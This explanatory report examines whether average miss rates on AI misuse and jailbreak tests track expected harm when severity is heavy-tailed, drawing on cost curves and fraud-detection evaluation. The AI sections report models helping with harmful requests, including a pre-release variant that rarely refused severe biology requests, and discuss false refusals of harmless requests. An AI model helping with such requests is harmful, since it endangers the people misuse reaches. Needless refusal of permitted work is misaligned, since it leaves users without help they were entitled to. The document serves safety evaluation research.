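# Do average scores on AI misuse tests predict expected harm when severity is heavy-tailed?

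## What a misuse test measures and what expected harm is

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model helps with harmful requests, or how well its safeguards stop it from helping. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and academics and independent testers run their own. The result is usually a single percentage, either the share of harmful requests that the model refused or the share that it helped with. Every request counts equally in that percentage, but some requests could lead to far more harm than others. Help with a fake product review may cost somebody a few dollars, while help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. So the percentage may not be a good guide to how much harm to expect from a model.

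### From a list of requests to a rate

The ingredients are a list of harmful requests, a model that answers them, a judge that marks each answer, and an average of the marks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set this out formally. A request $P_i$ goes to a model $L$, and a judge $J$ (a person, a word filter or another AI model) gives the response a 1 if the model did the harmful thing and a 0 if it did not. The miss rate is the average over all $n$ requests:

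$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i))$$

Researchers call the same number the attack success rate when the requests are adversarial, meaning that somebody has reworded or disguised them to get past the model's refusals (a "jailbreak"). It is the field's standard measure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 66 report it.

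The lists mix very different harms. *HarmBench* (2024), an early attempt at a standard test, covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists copyright, misinformation, cybercrime, and chemical and biological harm among HarmBench's categories. Reproducing a copyrighted text and assisting with a chemical weapon each count as one failure. Companies can also reduce their results to a single figure. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the figure doesn't show which requests make up the remaining 8.5%.

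The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same answers, and one of them labelled half of the answers by hand. For the same 520 answers from Llama-3, an older open model from Meta, a classifier built for HarmBench put the attack success rate at 1.9%, OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 7.7%, and the human labels put it at 5.0%. The errors also varied with the topic of the request. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the human found, and 14 of those 16 concerned misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 34 answers that the human had not counted as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A plain average counts a false alarm about a bomb the same as one about a fake review, but weighting the marks by harm would make the false alarms about weapons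 count for far more.

A rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The comparison in effect counted a request as a success for the new attack if the best of 392 sampled answers passed the judge, but it scored the older attack on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Both ways of counting are reasonable, since some attackers are persistent and some are not, but "the probability of a miss" means little unless the tester specifies the number of tries.

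### Two kinds of error

A model that either helps or refuses in effect classifies requests as harmful or harmless. Helping with a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false refusal. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A test that counts only misses is easy to pass, because a model that refuses everything never misses. *XSTest*, by Röttger and colleagues, therefore tests for both errors by pairing harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that are unsafe. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists it with 450 items.

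Developers openly trade false refusals against misses. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the model's safeguards conservatively. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests and reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI reported a Pareto improvement for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it reduced at least one of the two errors without increasing the other. How many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one miss depends on how much harm each error does. When nobody knows that, cost curves, a tool from machine learning, can still compare classifiers. Misses can differ in harm by a factor of thousands or millions, while most false refusals probably differ by a modest factor, so the problem with averages lies mainly with misses.

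### Severity, exposure and expected harm

The severity of a request is the harm that follows, on average, if the model helps with it, in deaths, money or another stated unit. (The average includes all the people who ask and then do nothing.) Exposure is how often that kind of request reaches the model in real use. Write $s_i$ for the severity of request $i$, $e_i$ for its exposure and $p_i$ for the probability that the model helps with it. Expected harm is the sum over requests of the product:

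$$H=\sum_i e_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

Suppose first that every request has the same exposure, so that each of the $n$ requests arrives once. The mean harm per request is then the average of $p_i s_i$. To see how it relates to the miss rate, write each $p_i$ as the mean $\bar p$ plus a deviation, and each $s_i$ as the mean $\bar s$ plus a deviation, and multiply out:

$$p_i s_i=\bar p\,\bar s+\bar p\,(s_i-\bar s)+\bar s\,(p_i-\bar p)+(p_i-\bar p)(s_i-\bar s)$$

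Now average over all requests. The two middle terms vanish, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average of the last term is the covariance of $p$ and $s$, which is positive if the model tends to miss on severe requests and negative if it tends to miss on mild ones. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i s_i=\bar p\,\bar s+\mathrm{Cov}(p,s)$$

Mean harm equals the mean miss probability times mean severity, plus the covariance. Dividing by mean severity gives the severity-weighted miss rate, the share of total severity that falls on requests the model helps with:

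$$W=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,s)}{\bar s}$$

If misses are uncorrelated with severity, the covariance is zero and the plain miss rate needs no correction for severity, however unequal the severities are. Two models tested on the same list would then rank the same way by miss rate and by expected harm. Unequal severities distort the average only when misses are correlated with severity, whether positively or negatively.

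The same identity holds for unequal exposures if every average in it weights requests by how often they arrive. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly note that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends on an assumed distribution of requests, and that authors seldom state which one they assume. A list with ten prompts in each category implies that every category is equally common, whether or not its compiler intended this.

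Equal weighting is therefore a choice of weights. It matches expected harm for every possible pattern of misses only if exposure times severity is the same for each request. A request ten thousand times as severe as another would have to arrive one ten-thousandth as often. Rarity offsets severity to some extent, and the two may nearly cancel for some pairs of harms, but they are very unlikely to cancel across a whole list.

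### One hundred requests

In a hypothetical list of 100 requests with equal exposure, ninety have severity 1, nine have severity 100 and one has severity 10,000, so the total severity is 10,990. Model A helps with ten of the severity-1 requests and refuses the rest. Model B helps only with the severity-10,000 request.

Suppose Model A has a miss rate of 10% and does 10 units of harm, while Model B has a miss rate of 1% and does 10,000 units. B looks ten times as safe as A by the usual score, the miss rate, but does a thousand times as much harm. When misses are weighted by severity, the miss rates are about 0.09% for A and 91% for B.

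The correlation between misses and severity is almost perfect for Model B. For Model A it is only about −0.04, which most researchers would treat as no correlation. Yet it accounts for the whole drop from 10% to 0.09%, because the covariance scales with the standard deviation of severity, which on this list is nine times the mean. A tester who found the −0.04 and went back to the plain average would overstate A's harm about a hundredfold.

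Even when misses are unrelated to severity, the miss rate is only a limited guide to harm on such a list. Suppose a third model helps with ten requests picked at random. Over many such draws, its harm averages 1,099 units, as a 10% miss rate implies. But nine draws in ten leave out the worst request, and the harm in those averages 100 units. When a draw includes the worst request, the harm exceeds 10,000 units.

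### Heavy tails

Severities like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are frequent and large enough to dominate the total. Wealth has a heavy tail too, since one very rich spectator in a full stadium can own more than everyone else there combined. Human height doesn't, because the tallest adult in the stadium is perhaps a third taller than average, and leaving that person out would hardly change the crowd's combined height.

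Power laws are a common family of heavy tails, and a single number, the tail index $\alpha$, describes how heavy each one is. The chance of exceeding a value $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller index means a heavier tail. Doubling $x$ cuts that chance to a quarter when the index is 2, but only to a half when it is 1.

The list of 100 requests follows this pattern with an index of one half, so each hundredfold rise in severity makes a request ten times rarer. That is a very heavy tail. Whether real harms have a similar one has to be measured, and researchers have tried to do this for terrorism, epidemics and cyber losses. To see roughly how much the index matters, we can change it while keeping the same 90, nine and one requests and the same two models.

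| Tail index | Severity of the 90, the nine and the one | Model A, severity-weighted miss rate | Model B, severity-weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tail (all equal) | 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1, 3.2, 10 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 1, 10, 100 | 3.6% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1, 100, 10,000 | 0.09% | 91% |

Model A misses ten times as often as Model B in every row. The two models do equal harm when the tail index is 2, and B does more harm with any heavier tail. The index at which they do equal harm would be different for other patterns of misses.

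### Where real misses fall

Models A and B are extreme cases, but milder versions of both occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at an earlier study's list of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, the models in that study helped with 31% to 52% of the prompts, and with more than 80% in categories such as adult content. One of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. The models are several generations old, but a high miss rate on a list like this can still consist largely of answers that harm nobody.

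Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a test covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer chat service, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, a miss rate of 5.33%. The earlier Claude Opus 5 had missed 3.66%. With those instructions, Fable 5.1's miss rate fell to 0.47%, while its false refusal rate was 0.34%, compared with 0% without them. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from one area, illegal substances. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades such answers strictly, and many of the flagged ones actively discouraged drug use. The nearly 50% higher miss rate therefore suggests a much smaller rise in harm, if any. In longer conversations,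 however, Fable 5.1 without added instructions also did worse than its predecessor Mythos 5 on biological weapons, where misuse could be far more severe.

A model's failures can also be concentrated among the most severe requests. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant with the outer layer of safety filters switched off rarely refused one severe kind of biology request. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. The failure was in one layer of an unreleased model, so it is not evidence that anyone was harmed. But an average score might barely reflect such a failure. If these requests made up one in a hundred items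 on a mixed list, a model that helped with all of them would lose only one percentage point.

Misses could be concentrated among either mild or severe requests. Developers train hardest against the worst requests and put extra filters around them, which should make misses more common among mild ones. Anthropic's own reviewers found that Fable 5.1 kept declining the most dangerous operational steps even where it engaged further than they liked. But a capable attacker with a serious purpose will spend effort on the severe requests and very little on mild ones such as fake reviews. Whether an average miss rate predicts expected harm depends on which effect is stronger in real models, given how unequal real severities are. If it doesn't predict harm, testers need weights that nobody yet knows very well.

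## Credit screening: how cost curves compare classifiers when costs are unknown

People who build classifiers have long had to compare them without knowing what each error will cost. In the 1990s Robert Holte helped to develop software that looked for oil spills in satellite radar images. Spills were rare, and the proportion of spills in the test images was unlikely to match what users would meet. The team also thought that each user should decide how many false alarms to accept for every spill found, so no single error rate could show which classifier was best for every user. ROC curves, an older plot from signal detection, contained the information needed to choose, but it was hard to read from them. *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* (Drummond and Holte, 2000) proposed the cost curve, which plots a classifier's expected cost against the unknown class mix and error costs. *Cost Curves*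 (Drummond and Holte, 2005) gives the full method.

### Two classifiers for credit applications

Drummond and Holte's standard example is a public data set of Japanese credit applications. The positive cases, 44.5% of the data, are approved applications, so a miss means rejecting an application that deserved approval and a false alarm means approving one that did not. They trained two programs on these data. C4.5, then a state-of-the-art method, builds a decision tree that can use many attributes of each application, while 1R, which Holte had written, uses only one. One attribute can be enough for good accuracy. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"* (Holte, 2006) reports results for what is evidently the same data set. A one-level tree was 85.5% accurate and a two-level tree 84.2%, compared with 55.5% for putting every application in the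 larger class.

A lender choosing between the programs can't rely on the 44.5% approval share, since 70% of the applications in a similar German data set are approved. Drummond and Holte remark that the two countries may differ, but that it is plausible neither figure reflects reality. The lender may also not know how much worse a bad loan is than a lost customer.

### From two error rates to a line

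Suppose at first that both errors cost the same. Expected cost is then the error rate, and the only unknown is $p(+)$, the share of positives among the cases the classifier will be used on, which may differ from the shares in the training and test data. If no case is positive, the only possible errors are false alarms, so the error rate equals the false alarm rate. If every case is positive, it equals the miss rate. In between, it is a weighted average of the two, so plotting it against $p(+)$ gives a straight line.

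Now let the errors have different costs, $C(\text{miss})$ and $C(\text{false alarm})$. Writing $p(-)$ for $1-p(+)$, the average cost per case is

$$\text{miss rate}\times p(+)\,C(\text{miss})+\text{false alarm rate}\times p(-)\,C(\text{false alarm})$$

A classifier that got every case wrong would have both rates equal to 1. Its cost, the highest possible, would be $p(+)C(\text{miss})+p(-)C(\text{false alarm})$. The share of this maximum that comes from misses is the probability-cost:

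$$PC(+)=\frac{p(+)\,C(\text{miss})}{p(+)\,C(\text{miss})+p(-)\,C(\text{false alarm})}$$

Dividing the average cost by the maximum gives the normalised expected cost, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{miss rate}\times PC(+)+\text{false alarm rate}\times\bigl(1-PC(+)\bigr)$$

This is the same straight line as before with new labels on the axes. An analyst draws it by marking the false alarm rate on the left edge of the plot and the miss rate on the right edge, then joining them. The horizontal axis combines the class frequency and the two costs into one number between 0 and 1. Doubling the cost of a miss moves a lender as far along this axis as doubling the odds that an application is good.

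On the credit data, the two lines cross at a PC(+) of 0.445. C4.5 has the lower expected cost to the left of that point, and 1R to the right. The advantage is the vertical gap between the lines, which grows steadily from zero at the crossing towards each edge. Drummond and Holte draw the gap without printing the error rates behind it, but the position of the crossing determines the ratio between the gaps at the two edges. C4.5's largest advantage, at the left edge, is about four fifths of 1R's, at the right edge.

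The crossing coincides with the share of approved applications in the data, so with equal costs the programs make mistakes equally often on that mix. A researcher who compared only error rates would find no difference between them. A lender for whom a bad approval costs five times as much as a wrongful rejection has a PC(+) of about 0.14 on the same mix, and would do better with C4.5. A lender with equal costs and the German share of good applications has a PC(+) of 0.70, and would do better with 1R, provided that the programs' error rates stay the same on those applications.

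The statisticians Niall Adams and David Hand considered a similar plot in 1999 and rejected it. If an analyst knows only the ratio of two costs, the costs may be 2 and 1 or 20 and 10, so the line's height can't be read as an amount of money. Adams and Hand preferred an index that records which classifier has the lower cost at each ratio, but not by how much. Drummond and Holte agree that absolute costs can't be determined. They reply that multiplying both costs by ten also multiplies the maximum cost by ten, so cost as a fraction of the maximum stays the same. That seems right, but the plot still doesn't show how large the loss is, since a normalised cost of 0.05 could stand for fifty dollars or fifty deaths.

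### Trivial classifiers and the envelope

Labeling every case negative or every case positive requires no data. On a cost plot, the all-negative classifier is a diagonal line rising from zero to the maximum cost, and the all-positive classifier is the falling diagonal. A real classifier is worth using only where its line lies below both diagonals, an interval that Drummond and Holte call its operating range. They approximately repeated a 1999 experiment that compared ways of training C4.5 on sonar data at cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. Among classifiers trained by duplicating examples of one class, the best operating range was 0.28 to 0.75. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 lay outside that range, so none of those classifiers was worth using at those ratios.

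Trivial classifiers become harder to beat as positives become rarer. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, calculated the performance of the best possible classifier when the two classes follow overlapping bell curves. If that classifier has a 10% error rate on balanced classes, its cost there is 80% lower than that of the better trivial classifier. The saving falls to about 50% when the imbalance is 10 to 1, and to about 25% at 50 to 1. A high cost per miss has the opposite effect, because it moves PC(+) back towards the middle, but it does so by making false alarms worth accepting. Drummond and Holte, in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, conclude that users must put up with many false alarms if rare events are costly.

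Many classifiers produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Each threshold has its own miss rate and false alarm rate, which determine its line. The lowest line at each value of PC(+) forms part of the lower envelope, which shows the cost to a user who always picks the best available threshold. For a family of C4.5 trees on the sonar data, the envelope never rises above 25%. This slightly understates the cost, because the analyst picks each lowest line using the same test data that measured it. Drummond and Holte recommend retesting the chosen combination on fresh data.

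### The same information as an ROC curve

An ROC plot has the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of positives caught, which is one minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis. A classifier with a fixed threshold is a point there and a line in the cost plot. The reverse also holds: a line in the ROC plot with slope $S$ becomes a point in the cost plot, at

$$PC(+)=\frac{1}{1+S}$$

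The line that joins two classifiers in an ROC plot has the slope at which their expected costs are equal. That line corresponds to the point where their lines cross in the cost plot. Because of this point-line duality, either plot can be converted into the other without losing information. The outer boundary of a set of ROC points (its convex hull) corresponds to the lower envelope of the cost lines.

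Cost plots are easier to read than ROC plots, which show costs only as slopes that are hard to judge by eye. The point where two ROC curves cross has little to do with the range in which either classifier has the lower cost, although it looks as if it should. Drummond and Holte, in *What ROC Curves Can't Do (and Cost Curves Can)*, explain that they invented cost curves by rescaling the slope, which runs from zero to infinity, to run from 0 to 1. They still prefer ROC curves for some jobs, such as choosing which cases a team with a fixed workload should examine.

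### Confidence bands

Error rates come from samples, so the lines are uncertain. In a small example from Drummond and Holte, a classifier gets 16 of 20 positive cases and six of ten negative cases right. They simulate new test results from these rates, always with 20 positives and ten negatives, and draw a line for each result. With 100 such lines (they advise at least 500 for accurate work), the fifth lowest and fifth highest at each value of PC(+) mark a 90% band. The band tends to be narrow near the test set's own mix of cases and wide at the edges, where only one kind of case counts. The right edge may be the part that matters when misses are rare and very costly.

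Two classifiers can perform differently even when their confidence bands overlap. Classifiers tested on the same cases often fail on the same ones, and subtracting one line from the other then cancels much of the sampling error. The proper test resamples the cases, keeping both classifiers' answers to each case together, and builds a confidence band for the difference. In one of Drummond and Holte's illustrations, the difference is significant only where PC(+) exceeds 0.7.

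### A strict model and a lenient one

Holte and Drummond's *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* lists studies that applied the method outside credit, to landslides, tumours, shipping containers, fingerprints and software faults. In the landslide study, one model was best below a PC(+) of 0.8 and another was best above it, so a planner only had to know whether a district's PC(+) was above or below 0.8. The following application to AI refusals is this report's own derivation and uses invented numbers.

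A strict model misses 2% of harmful requests and falsely refuses 20% of harmless ones. A lenient model misses 10% and falsely refuses 3%. On a test that reports only misses the strict model looks five times as safe. Its cost line starts at 0.20 on the left and falls to 0.02 on the right, while the lenient model's line rises from 0.03 to 0.10. Writing $x$ for PC(+), the lines cross where

$$0.02x+0.20(1-x)=0.10x+0.03(1-x)$$

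This gives $0.17(1-x)=0.08x$, so $x=0.68$. The strict model is cheaper only when misses account for more than 68% of the maximum possible cost.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. The strict model makes 20 misses and 199,800 false refusals. The lenient model makes 100 misses and 29,970 false refusals. Choosing the strict model prevents 80 misses but adds 169,830 false refusals, or about 2,100 for each miss prevented. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 2,100 times as bad as a false refusal.

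The trivial classifiers have plain meanings here. One model helps with everything and the other refuses everything. Adding them gives four ranges:

| Cost of a miss, counted in false refusals | PC(+) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 | Below 0.03 | Help with everything |
| 33 to 2,100 | 0.03 to 0.68 | Lenient model |
| 2,100 to 40,000 | 0.68 to 0.98 | Strict model |
| Above 40,000 | Above 0.98 | Refuse everything |

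If a false refusal does $1 of harm, the model that refuses everything does the least harm overall once the average miss does $40,000 of harm. That figure is plausible for serious misuse, and it may help explain why a developer would block a whole dangerous topic while staying permissive elsewhere. But these thresholds depend on how common harmful requests are. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, every figure in the left-hand column rises about a hundredfold, and the strict model is the better choice only if a miss does more harm than roughly 210,000 false refusals.

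Sampling error can also make the choice between models uncertain. If the rates came from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and the two models' errors were independent, a normal approximation gives a 90% band for the difference in expected cost that includes zero for PC(+) between about 0.56 and 0.81. At one harmful request in 1,000, a tester couldn't say which model had the lower expected cost if a miss was as bad as about 1,250 to 4,300 false refusals. Outside that range the choice is fairly safe, even for a tester who has only a rough idea of the costs.

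### Averaging over the unknown costs

The area under a cost curve summarises it in a single number, which is the expected normalised cost if all values of PC(+) are equally likely. The area is 0.11 for the strict model and 0.065 for the lenient one, so the lenient model is better by this measure. An analyst who knows that misses are catastrophic and that PC(+) is above 0.68 should ignore that result. Adams and Hand made this objection to the area under the ROC curve, the most popular single-number summary. They wrote that an average over all cost ratios is "worthless" to someone who knows on which side of the crossing the true ratio lies. They suggested that experts supply a rough probability distribution over the costs instead, and Drummond and Holte adopted the idea for cost curves.

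In 2009 Hand took the criticism further. He showed that if each classifier uses the thresholds that minimize its loss, comparing areas under ROC curves amounts to averaging loss over cost ratios with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores, so two classifiers are judged by different standards. His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. The computer scientists Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the inconsistency stems from assuming loss-minimizing thresholds, and that the ROC area has a coherent meaning if users choose thresholds differently.

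For misuse, the choice of weights matters more than this dispute. The H-measure's original default gives most weight to cases where a miss and a false refusal are about equally serious. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the strict model is worth using only when a miss is over 2,100 times as serious as a false refusal, and the default gives those cases less than a millionth of the weight. Hand's method lets an analyst substitute other weights, but the analyst then has to justify them.

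Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri also objected to cost curves in *Brier Curves* (2011). The lower envelope shows the cost for a user who always finds the best threshold, but a threshold chosen on one data set may not be best on the next. A more realistic user treats the classifier's score as a probability and sets the threshold from the known costs. Plotting that user's loss gives a Brier curve, which never lies below the cost curve, and the gap between them is the loss added by treating the scores as probabilities. The area under the Brier curve (with relative cost on the horizontal axis and the class mix held fixed) equals the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. On another credit data set, two decision trees both had a Brier score of 0.126 on test cases, but the first had scored 0.068 on its training cases and the second 0.042. The second tree's larger increase from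 training to test revealed its overfitting. A refusal test that records only yes or no yields one fixed line per model, so the argument over thresholds applies mainly to safety filters that output a score.

Medical researchers generally use decision curve analysis. A doctor picks the risk $t$ at which treating and not treating seem equally good. At a threshold of 0.1, the doctor accepts nine needless treatments for each patient rightly treated. The net benefit of a model, with $n$ patients, is

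$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}$$

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proved that at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest loss on a Brier curve. The two refusal models have equal net benefit at a threshold of about one in 2,100, the same break-even point as before.

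The methods disagree when results are averaged over thresholds. Millard and colleagues show that decision curves hold the cost of a miss constant and vary the cost of a false alarm, while Brier curves hold the sum of the two costs constant. Either pattern may not fit a given clinic. In prostate screening, for instance, an older man loses fewer years of life to a missed cancer but faces more risk from a needless biopsy. Misuse probably fits neither default, since mainly the cost of a miss varies. Millard and colleagues recommend custom weights when the defaults don't fit. Their analysis also assumes that the share of positives is the same in the test data as in use, which is reasonable for a hospital's own records but not for a compiled list of harmful prompts.

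### One cost for every miss

Hand argued more broadly, in a 2006 article, that small differences between classifiers in the laboratory mean little because conditions in use are uncertain and keep changing. Holte accepted this as a general rule but offered cost curves as an exception, since they cover every class mix and every pair of costs. He conceded that they don't cover changes within a class. If next month's harmful requests differ in kind from those in the test, the miss rate changes and the line drawn from the test is wrong. Attackers who learn which requests get through will cause this kind of change.

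Heavy-tailed severity creates a more basic problem, because the formulas use a single $C(\text{miss})$ for every missed case. Drummond and Holte explicitly assume that the cost of an error depends only on the class of the case, and that total cost is the sum over cases. For credit this is a simplification, since a large bad loan costs more than a small one. Researchers on bank fraud have developed measures that give each case its own cost. For misuse, the assumption means that every miss counts equally, as in a plain miss rate, however severe the harm.

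The covariance identity for expected harm shows that the cost-curve formulas hold exactly if we set $C(\text{miss})$ to the mean severity of a harmful request and replace the plain miss rate with the severity-weighted miss rate. On the plot, this moves only the right end of each line.

Weighting misses by severity can move the right ends of the lines a long way. On the earlier list of 100 requests, where the worst one carries 91% of the total severity, the strict model misses two and the lenient model misses ten. Suppose the strict model misses the worst request and a mild one, while all ten of the lenient model's misses are mild. The right end of the strict model's line rises from 2% to 91%, and the right end of the lenient model's line falls from 10% to 0.09%. The lines no longer cross, and the lenient model's line is lower at every value of PC(+). Now suppose the lenient model's ten misses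 include the worst request and the strict model's two do not. The crossing moves from 0.68 to about 0.16. At one harmful request in 1,000, the strict model is then the better choice once the mean severity of a harmful request exceeds about 190 false refusals, down from 2,100. Both cases have the same miss rates and false refusal rates as the original example.

An analyst could also split the harmful requests into several classes, each with its own cost. Drummond and Holte note that their mathematics extends to any number of classes, though the plot does not, and that the confidence bands get worse when each class has few examples. With a heavy tail, the most severe class is likely to have the fewest examples but account for most of the harm.

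## Bank fraud: evaluation when every missed case has its own cost

A cost curve assigns the same cost to every miss, but a missed fraud can cost a bank anywhere from less than a euro to many thousands of euros. The bank usually learns the amount soon afterwards. Researchers have used records of these losses to compare fraud detectors, and have often found that the detector that makes the fewest mistakes is not the one that loses the bank the least money.

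### What a miss and an alarm cost

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) builds on a cost table that David Hand and others proposed in 2008. A bank loses the whole amount, $A_i$, when it lets a fraudulent transaction through. If it investigates a transaction, it pays a fixed fee, $c_f$, for checking it and contacting the card holder, whether or not the transaction is fraudulent.

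| | Legitimate transaction | Fraudulent transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lets it through | 0 | $A_i$ |
| Bank investigates | $c_f$ | $c_f$ |

These costs imply a different decision threshold for each transaction. Suppose a classifier estimates that transaction $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs $q_iA_i$ on average and investigating it costs $c_f$ for certain, so the bank should investigate if

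$$q_i>\frac{c_f}{A_i}$$

With a fee of €10, the threshold is 1% for a transaction of €1,000 and 50% for one of €20. A transaction below €10 is never worth investigating. The bank should stop a €1,000 transfer that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, because letting it through costs €100 on average. The rule only works if the probabilities are accurate. A score that only ranks transactions by suspicion can't be compared with the threshold.

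A safety filter on an AI model could use the same rule. If a false refusal does $1 of harm and helping with a certain kind of harmful request does $10,000, the filter should refuse once the chance that the request is harmful exceeds one in 10,000.

The savings measure compares the losses with a detector to the losses without one:

$$\text{savings}=\frac{\sum_{\text{caught frauds}}A_i-c_f\times\text{number of alarms}}{\sum_{\text{all frauds}}A_i}$$

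If investigating were free, savings would be the share of the fraudulent money that the detector catches, which is one minus the severity-weighted miss rate. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) uses a more general version for problems other than fraud. Its baseline is the cheaper of two trivial policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything. Savings are negative when using the classifier is worse than having none.

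### The best detector and the cheapest one

Correa Bahnsen and his co-authors compared 29 methods on five data sets, repeating the random choice of training data 50 times. The largest set held 236,735 card transactions from a European payment processor, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. The others concerned cable customers who might leave, two groups of borrowers who might default, and bank clients who might accept a savings offer. In each, the cost of a miss varied from person to person. The accuracy measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the share of frauds caught and the share of alarms that are real frauds. It ignores the amounts of money involved.

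| Data set | Savings of the method with the best F1 | Highest savings of any method |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 31.7% | 73.5% |
| Departing customers | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| Borrowers, first set | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Borrowers, second set | 18.5% | 31.5% |
| Savings offer | 31.3% | 49.7% |

The method with the best F1 did not have the highest savings on any of the five data sets, but on two of them the gap was much smaller than the variation between runs, so only three of the reversals are clear. The worst was on card fraud, where the three methods with the highest F1, all ordinary decision trees, ranked 22nd, 24th and 25th out of 29 by savings. The rankings by F1 and by savings had a correlation of 0.65 across the five data sets, but the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.35 on the fraud data alone.

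Unequal amounts explain only part of this. F1 also penalises false alarms heavily, while a bank that pays little per investigation can afford many of them. A fairer test of equal weighting would count false alarms and misses separately, and Petrides and Verbeke (2020), in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*, report enough detail to do that. They used a public set of 284,807 European card transactions from two days in September 2013, training their models mostly on the first day and testing them on the second. They required a false alarm rate of at most 3%, roughly what they thought a card company's investigators could handle.

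The best model that ignored costs was a single decision tree. One of the best cost-sensitive models was a forest of 100 trees, each of which applied a cost-based threshold before voting.

| | Single tree | Cost-sensitive forest |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 0.903 | 0.891 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10% | 1.83% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 31.8% |
| Share of fraudulent money missed | 51.7% | 11.3% |

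The tree beat the forest on all three usual measures but missed more than four times as much money. The frauds it missed were on average about 1.8 times as large as the average fraud, while those the forest missed were about a third as large as the average. Petrides and Verbeke published results for 15 cost-sensitive models on these data. All 15 caught more of the money than the tree, although 10 caught fewer frauds and 14 had a lower AUC. Petrides and Verbeke selected these models for the amount of money caught, so the count doesn't show how often such reversals occur among all the models they tried.

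In a charity mailing, each letter cost $0.68 and donors gave different sums. The most profitable model made $13,770 on the test list, compared with $10,560 from writing to everybody and $95 from an ordinary decision tree. Yet the most profitable model had an AUC of 0.458, which is worse than guessing, while the decision tree had an AUC of 0.594. The most profitable model selected a larger share of the non-donors than of the donors, but the 69% of donors it selected gave about 83% of the money.

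A model that saves more money can also be more accurate. Höppner and colleagues used the same public card data to compare logistic regression and boosted decision trees with versions trained to minimise expected cost. The cost-trained versions saved more money and had better precision, recall and F1. Here all four models used the threshold $c_f/A_i$, whereas Petrides and Verbeke's single tree did not adjust its decisions for cost. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A bank that can't retrain its detector may still gain a lot by changing the threshold.

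Savings and F1 still conflicted under cost-based thresholds on a second data set, from a large bank, with 506 frauds among 31,763 transactions. The cost-trained logistic regression had the highest savings of the four models and the worst F1. Amounts were much larger in the bank data, where a third of frauds exceeded €5,000. In the public card data, a third were below €1.10 and another third were above €99.99. Compared with ordinary training, cost training reduced losses per transaction by €0.62 for logistic regression and €3.25 for boosted trees.

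### Axes that count money

An ROC plot counts cases on both axes, and critics had objected that it can't handle costs that vary from case to case. Fawcett adapted the plot to handle such costs in *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs* (2006). According to Dirks and Poole's *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020), the horizontal axis of the adapted plot shows the share of the total possible false alarm cost, and the vertical axis shows the share of the total possible benefit from catching positive cases.

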